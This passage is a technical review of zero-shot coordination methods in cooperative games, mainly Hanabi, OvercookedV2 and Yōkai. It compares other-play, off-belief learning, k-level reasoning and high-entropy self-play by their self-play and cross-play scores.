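Hanabi's color symmetries are obvious from the rules, but in other games a designer may miss some symmetries. Treutlein and colleagues note that finding them all is in general as hard as deciding whether two networks of points and lines have the same structure. Missing some can lower cross-play scores, as happened in OvercookedV2, a cooking game in which players may have different information. Earlier researchers had relabelled the ingredients and reported a cross-play score of 47 for other-play in one kitchen. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, used the same relabelling but centered each agent's view on the agent itself, and got 116.8. With the original view, the agents had formed conventions about fixed positions in the kitchen, which relabelling the ingredients did not prevent.

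One response is to have the training method find the symmetries. *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (Bullard, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to do this step by step for agents that communicate through costly signals, such as a robot moving its limbs. Another response is to do without symmetries. Hu and colleagues had found that k-level reasoning, in which each agent learns to respond to a less sophisticated one, coordinated poorly in Hanabi. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) reports competitive results from training all the levels at the same time.

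Muglich and colleagues' 2025 paper widens the definition of a symmetry. Suppose two actions lead through different states to the same total reward. Swapping them changes the game, so the swap is not a symmetry in the original sense, but separate teams could still settle on different actions and fail when their members are paired. Under the wider definition, an expected-return symmetry only has to turn every optimal self-play policy into another optimal one. The definition uses policies that occasionally explore, so it also covers situations that perfect play would never reach. All the original symmetries meet this condition, and usually others do too.

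To learn these symmetries in Hanabi, each designer trains six self-play policies and freezes them. The designer then picks two actions to swap and trains a neural network to alter the observations so that the frozen policies still score well under the swap. After trying 64 random swaps, the designer keeps the 11 transformations that best preserve the score and uses them for other-play. Designers do all of this separately. The table shows averages for groups of five agents, all trained with independent PPO, a standard learning method.

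| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 24.04 | 4.02 |
| With other-play, 120 known color symmetries | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| With other-play, 11 learned symmetries | 23.74 | 21.64 |

Eleven learned transformations did far better than a complete list of the color symmetries, which is strong evidence that most of the incompatible codes in these agents weren't just recolored versions of one another. But in a kitchen from OvercookedV2, the learned symmetries raised the cross-play average from 6.74 to 15.8 while lowering self-play from 162.33 to 27.81, so the agents became more compatible largely by getting worse at the task. The learned symmetries also don't solve the game with two levers and two rounds, because no relabelling turns repeating into switching.

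### Labels that mean something

Schelling's couple in the store could meet because "lost-and-found" meant something to both of them. Other-play discards this kind of information. *Learning Intuitive Policies Using Action Features* (2022) introduced a game in which such information matters. A hinter knows which of a guesser's cards is the target and shows one of her own cards as a hint. Each card has a number and a letter. If the target is 1B and the hinter has a 1B, people expect her to show it. If she shows something else, the guesser can infer that the target isn't 1B. But the rules attach no meaning to the hints, so matching each hint to an identical target is equivalent to any other consistent pairing of hints and targets. Relabelling each player's hints separately removes the resemblance between a hint and its target.

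Hu and colleagues reply that they were studying the case where designers have no shared labels. That assumption is reasonable for companies that describe the same road in different software, but less so for agents that will work with people, who share many labels. Their test with human players provides little evidence on the issue, because color names give no natural clue about which card to play in Hanabi.

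Shared labels can also make coordination fail. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, asked language models to write programs for small coordination games. In one game, the models independently matched letters to numbers in order and scored almost perfectly, where older methods would have taken a safe but lower reward. In another, one lever gave a slightly higher reward than the rest (1.01), but a big red arrow marked a different lever. Some programs chose the lever with the higher reward and others chose the one with the arrow, so they often failed to match. Alphabetical order is also unreliable because it depends on the language, with "cat" before "dog" in English but "Hund" (dog) before "Katze" (cat) in German.

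### Inference about the partner

Other-play can reward an agent for learning from its partner's behavior. The partner keeps the same relabelling throughout a game, so its early moves can help predict its later ones. In the three-lever game, for example, the best plan depends on the partner's first move. But the partner is always a relabelled copy of the agent. Training therefore gives the agent no reason to prepare for a partner with a different plan, so a player who repeats is unprepared for one who switches.

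Benintendi and colleagues tested other-play in a game where avoiding arbitrary codes isn't enough to succeed. Two agents have seven steps to point at any of five cards, then each privately chooses one, and they score 1 if their choices match. Across 48 seeds, ordinary self-play agents matched perfectly with their training partners but no more often than chance with others. Other-play agents did no better than chance with either.

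The researchers then gave each other-play agent its partner's attention map, which shows the parts of the image that the partner's network weights most heavily. They also trained each agent to attend to the cards its partner would attend to next. These agents scored 0.872 in self-play and 0.823 in cross-play. Agents without the partner's map did no better than those trained with plain other-play, and agents trained without other-play again developed private codes.

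The failure of plain other-play counts less against the method than it seems to, because those agents couldn't see where their partner was pointing and so had nothing to infer from. A grid world where two agents must collect apples together is a fairer test, because the agents can see the whole grid. Even there, other-play agents tended to attend to their own surroundings and fail to agree on an apple in time. The attention method did best, but it needs a partner that broadcasts its attention map, which an agent built differently might not do.

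Relabelling can also prepare an agent for partners with different conventions. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Hammond, Craggs and colleagues, 2024) adds relabelled copies of the training partners and trains one agent as a best response to all of them. If the original partners all drive on the right, the agent also practices with mirrored copies that drive on the left. It then benefits from watching which side a new partner uses, whereas other-play would favor a policy that works without knowing the partner's side. In Hanabi, this method improved on earlier results with unfamiliar teammates.

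## Off-belief learning and the literal reading of actions

Other-play doesn't rule out codes that treat every color alike. All such codes require a player to infer from a partner's action what the partner saw, and *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) targets this inference. In off-belief learning, an agent interprets past actions as if a fixed base policy had chosen them. When it plans ahead, it expects everyone to follow the new policy it is learning. If the base policy is random, the agent learns from an action only what the rules guarantee. A policy that uses only this information is called grounded.

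### The cat and dog game

Alice sees an animal, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. Bob is behind a barrier and can't see it. Alice can turn a light on, leave it off, give up 3 points to remove the barrier, or end the game and collect 1 point for the team. If she doesn't end the game, Bob then either guesses the animal or leaves, and leaving also earns 1 point. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. These are the payoffs in Forkel and colleagues' version. In the original, removing the barrier loses 5 points and leaving earns 0.5.

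Agents trained by self-play signal with the light, which carries no penalty, and earn 10. But "on" can mean cat or dog, and separate training runs settle on one or the other by chance. When Hu and colleagues paired agents from ten runs, about half the pairs scored 10 and the rest −10.

Off-belief learning with a random base policy gives a different result. A random Alice picks each of her four moves a quarter of the time, whichever animal she sees. If the light is on, Bob's belief is therefore

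P(cat | on) = (¼ × ½) / (¼ × ½ + ¼ × ½) = ½

At even odds, a guess has an expected value of ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0, so Bob leaves and collects 1. If the barrier is gone, he can see the animal and earns 10. Alice plans for a Bob who behaves this way. Using the light or ending the game will earn 1, while removing the barrier will earn 10 − 3 = 7, so she removes it. The pair earns 7 even if the two agents come from different training runs. With the original payoffs they earn 5, as Hu and colleagues' agents did in both self-play and cross-play.

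Other-play would also produce a policy that removes the barrier, but only if a designer first supplied the symmetry that swaps the animals. Off-belief learning doesn't need to be given that symmetry.

### The belief and value formulas

Let τ be the full record of a game so far, including what is hidden, and let τⁱ be the part that player i has observed. In this section the subscripts on π number the levels of training, not the players, so π₀ is the base policy and π₁ the new one. The player's belief about the full record is

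B₀(τ | τⁱ) = P(τ | τⁱ, π₀)

and the value of taking action a is

Q(a | τⁱ) = E[ R(s, a) + V₁(τ′) ], with τ drawn from B₀

Here s is the current state in τ, τ′ is the record after the action, and V₁(τ′) is the score the team can expect from then on if everyone follows π₁. The past enters only through π₀ and the future only through π₁. The new policy chooses each action with probability

π₁(a | τⁱ) = exp(Q(a | τⁱ)/T) / Σ exp(Q(b | τⁱ)/T)

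where the sum runs over all available actions b. The temperature T is a small positive number. The agent nearly always takes the best action, but it splits its choices evenly between equally good ones and never rules any action out completely.

Any base policy that ignores private information gives the same belief as a uniformly random one, because its action probabilities are the same for every possible hidden state and cancel in Bayes' rule. Hanabi breaks this condition slightly, as *The Convention Gap* points out, because a hint has to match at least one card, so the number of legal hints depends on the partner's hand. If Alice has ten other legal moves and picks at random, she gives a particular hint with probability 1/15 when Bob's hand allows five hints and 1/19 when it allows nine. After the hint, Bob should therefore consider the less varied hand a little more likely.

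### Why each level has one solution

In self-play on the cat and dog game, Bob's best response to the light depends on what Alice means by it, and what she should mean by it depends on how he will respond. Under two different codes, each player's choice is a best response to the other's. Off-belief learning removes this circular dependence by fixing Bob's interpretation in advance.

One can then solve for the policy backward from the end of the game. At the last move, the value of each action depends only on the rewards and the fixed belief, so the formula gives one set of probabilities. Given those probabilities, the previous move also has one solution, and so on back to the start. Designers who agree on π₀ and T should therefore arrive at the same policy, and cross-play should score as well as self-play. This argument applies only to turn-based games of limited length.

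Hu and colleagues also prove that the new policy can't do much worse than the base:

J(π₁) ≥ J(π₀) − t_max T/e

where t_max is the maximum number of moves and e is about 2.718. The proof replaces π₀ with π₁ one move at a time, starting from the end. No replacement can lower the expected score, apart from a loss of at most T/e because the agent doesn't always take the best action.

Off-belief learning doesn't guarantee a single solution when players move simultaneously. Hu and colleagues suggest putting the moves in order and hiding the first until both players have chosen. This restores a unique solution, but not necessarily a good one. In the lever game, the second player assumes that the first pulled a lever at random. Each of the nine equal levers therefore has an expected reward of 0.1, and the 0.9 lever has 0.09, so at a low temperature the second player picks among the nine. The first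 player anticipates this and does the same. Their average reward is about 0.11, compared with 0.9 for other-play, and repeating the procedure doesn't help.

### Learned beliefs and fictitious transitions

Calculating these beliefs exactly is impractical in Hanabi, so Hu and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate them. Training one level takes four steps:

1. The base policy plays many games. The belief model learns from them to predict a player's hidden hand from what that player has observed, one card at a time from oldest to newest.
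2. Agents then play training games with the new policy. On his turn, Bob chooses an action as usual.
3. The belief model draws a possible hand for Bob, and the simulator sets up a fictitious copy of the game in which he holds it. Bob's action takes place in the copy, and Alice responds as the new policy would if she saw that hand.
4. The rewards from these two moves, plus the estimated value of Bob's next turn in the copy, become the target for the value of his action. The real game then continues with the action he chose.

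The earlier blue-card example shows how the copies prevent a code from forming. Bob's first card is either the blue 3, which is playable, or one of two blue 4s. Suppose Alice happens to start hinting blue only when she sees the 3. In self-play, Bob would learn to play the card, but in off-belief learning the belief model still draws a 4 two times in three. Playing the card fails in those copies, so Bob doesn't learn to trust the hint, and Alice gains nothing by giving it.

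Hu and colleagues note that ordinary self-play agents given the literal belief as an extra input would still form conventions, and the input would lose its meaning. Playing each training game with π₀ up to some turn and π₁ afterward would require no belief model, but the agent would learn very slowly because random players rarely reach the positions that good players do.

The belief model has a related problem, because it learns from games between random players, who score close to zero, and then has to interpret games between agents who score about 20. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Team Learning*, measured the effect in a version of Hanabi with two lives. With one draw per turn and no filter for impossible hands, the model produced a hand consistent with the known facts on only about 83% of turns. They then trained it partly on positions from the new policy's games. At each position,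 the model sampled a possible state, the base policy moved from there, and the result became a training example. The share of valid hands rose above 99.5%, and the level 1 cross-play score rose from 16.71 to 21.15. *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) avoided the problem by using exact beliefs.

### Adding levels

Off-belief learning with a random base policy produces a level 1 policy. Using that policy as the base produces level 2, and so on. Level 2 agents interpret a partner's actions as those of someone who shares useful facts and acts sensibly on them.

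Suppose again that the red stack is empty and Alice tells Bob that one of his cards is red. Three of the ten red cards are 1s, so if no other red cards are visible, a level 1 Bob thinks the card is playable with probability 0.3. A level 2 Bob also considers when a level 1 Alice would give this hint. If she would give it 40% of the time when the card is a 1 and 10% of the time when it isn't (figures invented for the example), the probability rises to

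(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.63

Hu and colleagues traced some of the agents' conventions back to such habits. To get its partner to play a card, a level 1 agent first names either the color or the rank, whichever is more likely to leave the partner with a card known to be playable. The next belief model learns this pattern, the next policy exploits it, and later levels refine it.

Level 1 agents knew both the color and the rank of more than 60% of the cards they played. About 28% of the time they knew only the rank, and on inspection those cards were safe to play whatever their color. They sometimes gambled on an unknown card late in the game, when hints had run low and they had lives to spare. At higher levels the agents played fewer fully known cards. *The Convention Gap* later found a matching pattern in the released agents, whose plays beat the literal odds by 1.6 percentage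 points at level 1 and 21.7 at level 5.

### Level-k reasoning

Behavioral economists had already built hierarchies like this to explain how people play unfamiliar games. In a level-k model, a level 0 player chooses at random or by some other simple rule, and a level k player gives the best response to a level k − 1 player. In the cognitive hierarchy model, a player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. These models fit the finding that people usually reason only a few steps deep, close to Lewis's guess of about four.

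Off-belief learning starts from the same uninformative point as level-k reasoning and also builds up one level at a time. But a level-k player assumes its partner acts at the lower level in the future as well as in the past. In the cat and dog game, a level 1 Alice expects Bob to choose at random among his three options. Removing the barrier then has an expected payoff of (10 − 10 + 1)/3 − 3, or about −2.7, so she ends the game and takes 1.

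Higher levels don't reliably fix this. A level 2 Alice would remove the barrier, because a level 1 Bob names an animal he can see. But a level 2 Bob has trained with an Alice who always ended the game, so he has never had a turn, and his responses to the light are arbitrary. A level 3 Alice can learn to exploit those responses, which creates a private code. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, agents trained with a cognitive hierarchy took the reward of 1 at level 1 and developed incompatible codes as soon as they moved to higher levels.

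Even in a turn-based game with no hidden information, a level-k hierarchy can need as many levels as the game has moves to reach the best policy. Off-belief learning reaches it at level 1, because players have nothing to infer from past actions and each already plans for a competent partner.

Cui and colleagues showed that much of k-level reasoning's poor results in Hanabi came from how researchers had trained it. The usual method is to train each level for a day, freeze it and start on the next. Cui and colleagues instead trained all the levels in parallel, so each agent learned to respond to a partner that was still changing. The table compares both versions with off-belief learning in the two-player game.

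| Level | Off-belief: self-play | Off-belief: cross-play | K-level in sequence: self-play | K-level in sequence: cross-play | K-level in parallel: self-play | K-level in parallel: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.95 | 4.55 |
| 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 10.36 | 10.08 | 14.97 | 15.67 |
| 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 13.32 | 13.10 | 20.00 | 20.67 |
| 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 15.63 | 14.18 | 21.28 | 21.05 |
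| 5 | – | – | 16.97 | 17.17 | 22.29 | 22.14 |

The first row shows how planning for a random partner lowers the score. Such a partner does not use hints, so a level 1 agent in the k-level hierarchy has little reason to give any. The off-belief agent ignores what its partner's past actions might imply, but it expects the partner to use the facts it provides, and this alone accounts for nearly 21 points.

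Self-play and cross-play scores are close in the sequential hierarchy, but the level 5 agents did much worse with level 4 agents from other runs than with those they had trained with. They averaged 22.77 with their training partners and 17.04 with the others, and lost all their lives in 0.4% and 19.8% of those games, respectively. When the levels trained in parallel, level 5 agents averaged 23.47 with their training partners and 23.16 with level 4 agents from other runs.

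Cui and colleagues attribute this to the randomness of the partners. Agents start out nearly random and become more decisive, so an agent that trains alongside its partner encounters many versions of it and can't depend on the details of any one. A model that inferred hidden cards from many versions of a level 1 agent had an average error of 1.70, compared with 1.58 for a model given only the final version. The changing partner therefore pushes an agent to rely on literal information, which off-belief learning makes it do directly.

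They also trained an agent alongside the hierarchy as a best response to all its levels, with more weight on the top two. It reached 23.29 in cross-play, a little below off-belief learning's 23.76, but this method doesn't need a simulator that can set up fictitious games. A parallel version of the cognitive hierarchy reached only 21.42, probably because hints from a mixture of weak and strong partners are less reliable.

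Off-belief learning also compares well with other-play. With the same kind of network, other-play scored 24.14 in self-play and 21.77 in cross-play. With three players, other-play's score fell further, from 23.98 to 17.36, while that of level 4 off-belief agents went from 23.38 to 23.02.

In practice the agents are not quite identical across runs, and errors build up from level to level. *Off-Team Learning* reran the original method with all levels training in parallel and found that the cross-play score peaked at 24.10 on level 3 and fell to 23.99 by level 5. Training the policies and belief models on games between neighboring levels raised the level 5 score to 24.30. Forkel and colleagues reached the same score in 2025 with six levels and a different learning algorithm, but each run took more than 240 hours of computing.

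### Theory of mind about a stipulated partner

Hu and colleagues connect the higher levels with theory of mind, and present the number of levels as a way to control how many steps of reasoning an agent performs. The level 2 Bob who hears "red" fits the definition of theory of mind in one respect, since he infers what Alice saw from what she did. A level 1 Alice has a different part of the ability. She draws no conclusions from Bob's past actions, but her plan to remove the barrier works only because he will act on what he then knows. A designer can also control the depth of reasoning by stopping at any level, and can explain a convention at one level from the behavior of the level below.

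The objection is that the agent reasons about a partner its designer has stipulated. Even in self-play, a level 2 agent interprets its partner's moves as those of a level 1 agent, although the partner is also level 2. The assumed and actual partners would match only if repeating the procedure led to a policy that reproduces itself. Hu and colleagues prove that such a policy would be close to an equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain much by changing strategy alone.

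With a real partner, the agent also ignores evidence about how that partner behaves. Suppose Alice and Bob play the cat and dog game repeatedly and see the animal after each round, and Alice turns the light on for every cat and leaves it off for every dog. A level 1 Bob will always give even odds on cat or dog. Suppose another Bob starts out treating every degree of reliability for the light as equally likely. After n consistent rounds, he puts the probability that the light is right at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After one round, a guess based on the light is worth more than leaving, and after five it is worth more than the 7 points from removing the barrier. Hayler and colleagues have since tested language models on a repeated version of this game.

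The Hanabi results suggest that this matters outside toy examples. Hu and colleagues paired their agents with Color Bot, which mostly uses color hints to point out playable cards, and Rank Bot, which uses rank hints. From level 1 to level 4, the average score with Color Bot rose from 13.21 to 21.78. With Rank Bot it rose from 10.83 to 15.99 at level 2, then fell to 14.46. Rank Bot signals in much the same way throughout the game, but an off-belief agent can't revise its assumptions about what the signals mean. Cui and colleagues trained a best-response agent on a whole hierarchy. It scored 17.62 with Color Bot and 17.01 with Rank Bot, and they suggest that it can adapt during a game.

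Reading actions literally can also bias an agent's estimates. *The Convention Gap* found that when the level 1 agent played with a level 5 partner, cards no hint had pointed to failed 78% of the time, compared with the 58% a literal reading predicted. The partner's choice not to hint at a card probably carried information that the level 1 agent ignored.

Hu and colleagues accept these costs because they are working on a different problem, zero-shot coordination, in which players start with no convention to discard and guessing at one is risky. Stipulating a partner also gives separately trained agents the same beliefs without contact. Hu and colleagues add that people working with strangers often share plain facts and avoid fragile inferences.

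"Off-Belief Learning" argues that the higher levels make only mild assumptions. Most competent partners choose useful actions and point out useful cards, whatever else their signals mean, so an agent that expects this will usually be right. Level 2 did better than level 1 with every partner tested, including a human proxy. Performance with Rank Bot declined after level 2, which suggests that the assumptions added after that level are less safe.

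These reasons apply best to a first meeting and weaken as a game goes on. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that people adapt to each other and introduce conventions within a single game, which off-belief learning doesn't capture, and they say that capturing this will require fundamentally new methods. *Off-Team Learning* tried a smaller change, adding 3,200 of Rank Bot's games to the training data. This gave the agent practice in the positions Rank Bot creates, but it still interpreted Rank Bot's actions as if they came from the level below. Its average score with Rank Bot rose from 14.47 to 15.66, each with a standard error of about 0.6.

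## High-entropy training in Hanabi and its test in Yōkai

Off-belief learning prevents private codes, but it needs several levels of training and a simulator that can set up fictitious games. Forkel and colleagues found that ordinary self-play can match off-belief learning in Hanabi if designers raise one setting, the strength of entropy regularisation. This training bonus for keeping action choices random delays an agent's commitment to one strategy.

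### Why randomness discourages codes

Entropy measures how random a choice is. For an agent that has observed τⁱ, it is

H = −Σ π(a | τⁱ) log π(a | τⁱ)

where the sum runs over the available actions. It is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. Each training update moves the policy partly toward a higher score and partly toward higher entropy, and the entropy coefficient α sets the weight on entropy.

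Training comes to rest when these two pressures balance. At that point, as Forkel and colleagues show,

π(a | τⁱ) = exp(Q(a | τⁱ)/α) / Σ exp(Q(b | τⁱ)/α)

where Q is the score the team can expect after an action. Off-belief learning uses the same formula, with the temperature T in place of α. Here, though, no fixed base policy settles what past actions mean, so a code can still form. A high α makes each player respond less strongly to what the other does.

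Suppose two players score 1 if they choose the same one of two levers and 0 otherwise. By chance, one player chooses the left lever 51% of the time, so left is worth 0.51 to her partner and right is worth 0.49. If α is 0.1, the partner chooses left 55% of the time under the formula. That gives the first player a stronger reason to choose left, and the pair soon has a convention. If α is 1, the partner chooses left only 50.5% of the time, and the preference fades. The threshold in this game is α = 0.5, above which training can only converge to both players choosing at random.

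### The theorem and its correction

Policy gradient methods adjust a policy in the direction that improves it fastest. If the adjustments are exact and infinitely small, the policy follows a smooth path called the policy gradient flow. Forkel and colleagues proved that every Dec-POMDP has a finite threshold for α above which this flow has exactly one resting point and reaches it from any starting policy.

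The policy at that point respects every symmetry of the game. Relabelling the colors in Hanabi, for example, turns one resting point into another. Since there is only one, relabelling must leave it unchanged. Separate training runs would therefore produce the same policy, and cross-play would score as well as self-play. Unlike other-play, this approach doesn't require a list of the symmetries.

The proof starts with an enormous α, where the score hardly matters and training can settle only on a policy that chooses at random. Lowering α a little shifts that policy without creating other places to settle. The theorem therefore guarantees that the agents will be compatible, but they might be compatible only because they all play almost at random.

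The theorem also assumes that the policy is a table with a separate entry for each action after each possible history. An earlier version of the paper also covered training with noisy estimates and steps of ordinary size, but Forkel and colleagues later found a mistake in that part of the proof that they couldn't fix. The theorem now covers only the exact flow, though they still conjecture that the wider claim is true. Hanabi agents use neural networks, noisy estimates and ordinary steps, so whether the result applies to them has to be tested by experiment.

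The form of the bonus matters too. The theorem's version makes each choice more random, but it doesn't reward an agent for reaching situations where it can be random later. Another common objective does reward this, because it adds future entropy to the score. Suppose two robots get to press any of ten buttons that do nothing, but only if they first swerve the same way. Under this objective, pressing buttons at random earns the bonus, so the robots have an extra reason to agree on right or left, and raising α strengthens that reason.

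### Taking the most probable action

A policy above the threshold may be too random to play well, so after training, Forkel and colleagues have each agent always take its most probable action. According to the formula, this is also the action with the highest value, so the change removes the randomness without discarding what the agent has learned. The resulting policy still respects the game's symmetries as long as the agent chooses uniformly at random among exactly tied actions.

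The agent, however, learned those values with a noisy partner. In the cat and dog game, where removing the barrier deducts 3 points, agents stopped forming codes at an α of about 8. Under the formula at α = 8.3, when Bob can see the animal, he names it correctly only 70% of the time, names the wrong one 6% of the time and leaves 24% of the time. Removing the barrier is therefore worth about 6.6 points before the deduction and 3.6 after it. Ending the game is worth 1 point, so Alice removes the barrier. Once both take their most probable actions, they earn 7 points.

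Forkel and colleagues then raised the cost of removing the barrier to 8. Removing it would still earn 2 with a Bob who always named the animal he saw, but with the noisy Bob, Alice expects −1.4, so she learns to end the game. Making Bob reliable after training doesn't change her choice, because she has already ranked ending the game first. If α is low enough for Bob to be reliable during training, the two agents form a code with the light instead. No single value of α leads to the best policy that respects the symmetry.

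Another of their games has a simpler version of the problem. Two players score 3 if both choose A, 3 if both choose B, 2 if both choose C, and nothing otherwise. With a nearly random partner, A and B are each worth about 1 and C about 0.67. After training, each player picks A or B with equal probability, for an average of 1.5, although both could have earned 2 by choosing C. Off-belief learning failed in the lever game for the same reason. Other-play would choose C in this game.

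### Near-perfect cross-play in Hanabi

High-entropy training works well in Hanabi. Forkel and colleagues trained agents with independent PPO, usually with four runs per setting. The higher entropy coefficient was 0.05, or 0.08 with five players. In testing, the agents took their most probable actions, and every player in a cross-play game came from a different run.

| Players | Self-play, α = 0.01 | Cross-play, α = 0.01 | Self-play, higher α | Cross-play, higher α |
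|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With two players, the higher coefficient lowered the self-play score by 0.03 points and raised the cross-play score by 9. The previous best cross-play score was 24.30, from off-belief learning. With five players, the remaining gap between self-play and cross-play shrank when the researchers used a network whose memory handles only public information. This network scored 23.73 in self-play and 23.59 in cross-play. A two-player run took more than 40 hours of computing, far less than six levels of off-belief learning.

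The researchers chose 0.05 because it did best of the ten coefficients they tried, but they trained new agents for the table, so its scores don't come from lucky runs. Agents also played almost perfectly with agents trained at a different coefficient if both coefficients were high and close together, so designers would not have to agree on an exact number. Agents that remembered only their latest observation needed much higher coefficients, perhaps because each of their signals has to carry more meaning.

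Results also depend on λ, a parameter that controls how far training relies on the critic, a second network that PPO agents use to estimate how well the game is going. A critic that happens to overrate one code can push the agents toward it. With α at 0.05, cross-play averaged 24.48 when λ was 0.9, but 16.18 when it was 0.8 and 7.94 when it was 0.5. With λ at 1, which removes the reliance on the critic, both self-play and cross-play fell to 14.96.

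The low-entropy scores are less stable than they appear in the table. The table gives 15.45 for agents with α at 0.01 and λ at 0.9, but in the experiment on λ, four agents with the same values averaged 22.78 in cross-play. With so few runs, one incompatible agent can change the average a lot.

### What a small gap measures

*A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) had already described R3D2, an agent that reads the game as text. A template turns each position into English, and a small language model processes both the position and each possible action. R3D2 trains by ordinary self-play, which does not target play with unfamiliar partners, yet in two-player games it scored about as well with agents from other training runs as with itself.

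Sudhakar and colleagues think this is because of how text represents symmetry. In the usual encoding, each color has its own place in a long string of bits, and the network has to learn that the places are equivalent. In text, two positions that differ only in color are the same except for a few words. Reading positions as text wasn't enough by itself, since agents that did so but chose from the usual fixed list of actions had lower cross-play scores.

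When training always leads to nearly the same policy, cross-play is effectively self-play. An agent's new partner interprets every hint as the agent does, so the agent has nothing to learn about that partner. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that cross-play scores are higher when the new partner is more like the old one. A near-perfect cross-play score shows that a method is reproducible, but it provides very little evidence of theory of mind.

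Sudhakar and colleagues call same-algorithm cross-play a "cheap proxy" for coordination with completely different agents or people. A stricter test pairs agents from different algorithms, which *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* calls inter-algorithm cross-play. Sudhakar's team ran this test with three agents per method. R3D2 did better with off-belief agents than ordinary self-play or other-play agents did. It also did better with ordinary self-play agents than off-belief agents did, although neither R3D2 nor the off-belief agents had trained for such a partner. Agents trained on games of two to five players cooperated more widely than those trained on one game size, perhaps because they had met more varied strategies.

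Forkel and colleagues paired their agents across seeds and coefficients but report no games with other algorithms, so their result does not show how a high-entropy agent would do with a partner that plays differently.

### Yōkai

Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Yōkai Learning Environment* that researchers can no longer use Hanabi to tell good methods apart. They propose Yōkai, a cooperative card game by Julien Griffon, as a harder test. Testing in Yōkai can also show whether methods that do well in Hanabi work in a different game.

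The players must sort face-down cards into groups by color. The full game has 16 cards in four colors, but most of the experiments use nine cards in three colors, arranged at the start in a three-by-three square. On each turn, a player privately looks at two cards and moves one card, keeping all the cards connected along their sides. The player then either turns over a hint card or places one that is already face up.

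A hint card shows one or more colors, and a player places it on a card to suggest that card's color. From then on, nobody can look at or move the card underneath. If a hint shows red and blue, the partner has to work out which color applies. Hints can be false, whereas the rules of Hanabi require hints to be true.

A player can end the game at the start of a turn instead of looking at cards. The team wins if every color forms a single group. It then earns 5 points for each hint card still face down, 2 for each one turned over but not placed, and 1 for each correct hint, and loses 1 for each wrong hint. A two-player team has four hint cards. If the players end the game after six turns with three correct hints on the table and one card face down, they score 8. If they go on to use the last hint correctly, they score 4. A team therefore scores more by stopping early, but it gets nothing if it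 stops before the cards are sorted.

To stop early, players have to learn from each other's moves. Suppose Bob knows that one card is blue. Alice looks at that card and another, then puts them next to each other. Bob can infer that the other card is blue too. If he later adds a third card to the group, Alice can infer that he understood her move and that the third card is also blue, even though she has never seen it.

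### How the methods compare in Yōkai

Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained 12 agents with each method in the two-player, nine-card game. To separate coordination from memory, they let the agents keep seeing the color of any card they had looked at. The table gives average scores and how often a team ended the game early and won.

| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Early wins, self-play | Early wins, cross-play |
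|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 7.5 | 1.6 | 89% | 18% |
| High entropy | 7.5 | 4.1 | 95% | 50% |
| Other-play | 6.6 | 4.8 | 84% | 63% |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 68% | 43% |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 77% | 53% |
| Off-belief learning, level 5 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 80% | 47% |

Every method did clearly worse in cross-play than in self-play. The agents labelled "ordinary self-play" already used an α of 0.05, which had been enough to nearly close the gap between the two in Hanabi. The high-entropy agents used 0.07. With unfamiliar partners, agents also misjudged when to end the game. When ordinary agents ended it early, they won 92% of the time in self-play and 50% in cross-play, compared with 93% and 83% for other-play agents.

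For comparison, five people aged 24 to 28 played 25 games in person. Each pair heard the rules, played one practice game and then five games that counted, without signaling to each other outside the game. They averaged 5.7 points, ended 65% of their games early and won all of those. Unlike the agents, they had to remember the cards, but they could get used to each other over several games. Five people can't represent human players in general, and Ruhdorfer and colleagues present the result only as a rough illustration.

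They stress that the ranking of methods has reversed. In Hanabi, high entropy comes first, then off-belief learning, then other-play. In Yōkai, other-play comes first and off-belief learning last. There is strong evidence that other-play beats off-belief learning in Yōkai, but only weak evidence that it beats high entropy, because the high-entropy average of 4.1 has a standard error of 0.8 and the difference of 0.7 could easily be chance.

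The case against high entropy is stronger with three players. The researchers raised α until self-play and cross-play scores matched, at 0.9 points each. By then the agents had learned to end the game on the first move. This sometimes wins because the cards start out sorted in about 4% of games, and a win with every hint card face down scores 25 points. The policy has no gap between self-play and cross-play, but it involves no cooperation. In cross-play, other-play scored 1.2 and ordinary self-play scored 0.2, though ordinary self-play reached 7.8 with familiar partners.

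Moderate entropy still helps when combined with other-play. Raising α from 0.01 to 0.05 increased other-play's two-player cross-play score from 1.1 to 4.8, but at 0.08 the agents learned almost nothing.

Off-belief learning faces two difficulties in Yōkai. Its fictitious games must run until the same player acts again, which takes eight steps instead of two because each turn has four parts. A random player also places hints without regard to color, so an agent that assumes such a partner learns nothing from a hint. In Hanabi, the same agent would still learn a true fact about the cards. This helps explain the low scores but not the gap at level 1, where the theory predicts that separately trained agents will behave alike. The gap suggests the training or the belief model was inaccurate, so the result may reflect this implementation more than the method. Ruhdorfer and colleagues do not determine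 the cause.

Tests in Yōkai show how much other-play depends on its list of symmetries. Each agent received its own random rearrangement of the colors and its own random rotation of the board, first with both changes together and then with each change alone.

| What the agents see differently | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Colors and rotation | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Colors only | 7.6 | 2.1 |
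| Rotation only | 6.4 | 4.8 |

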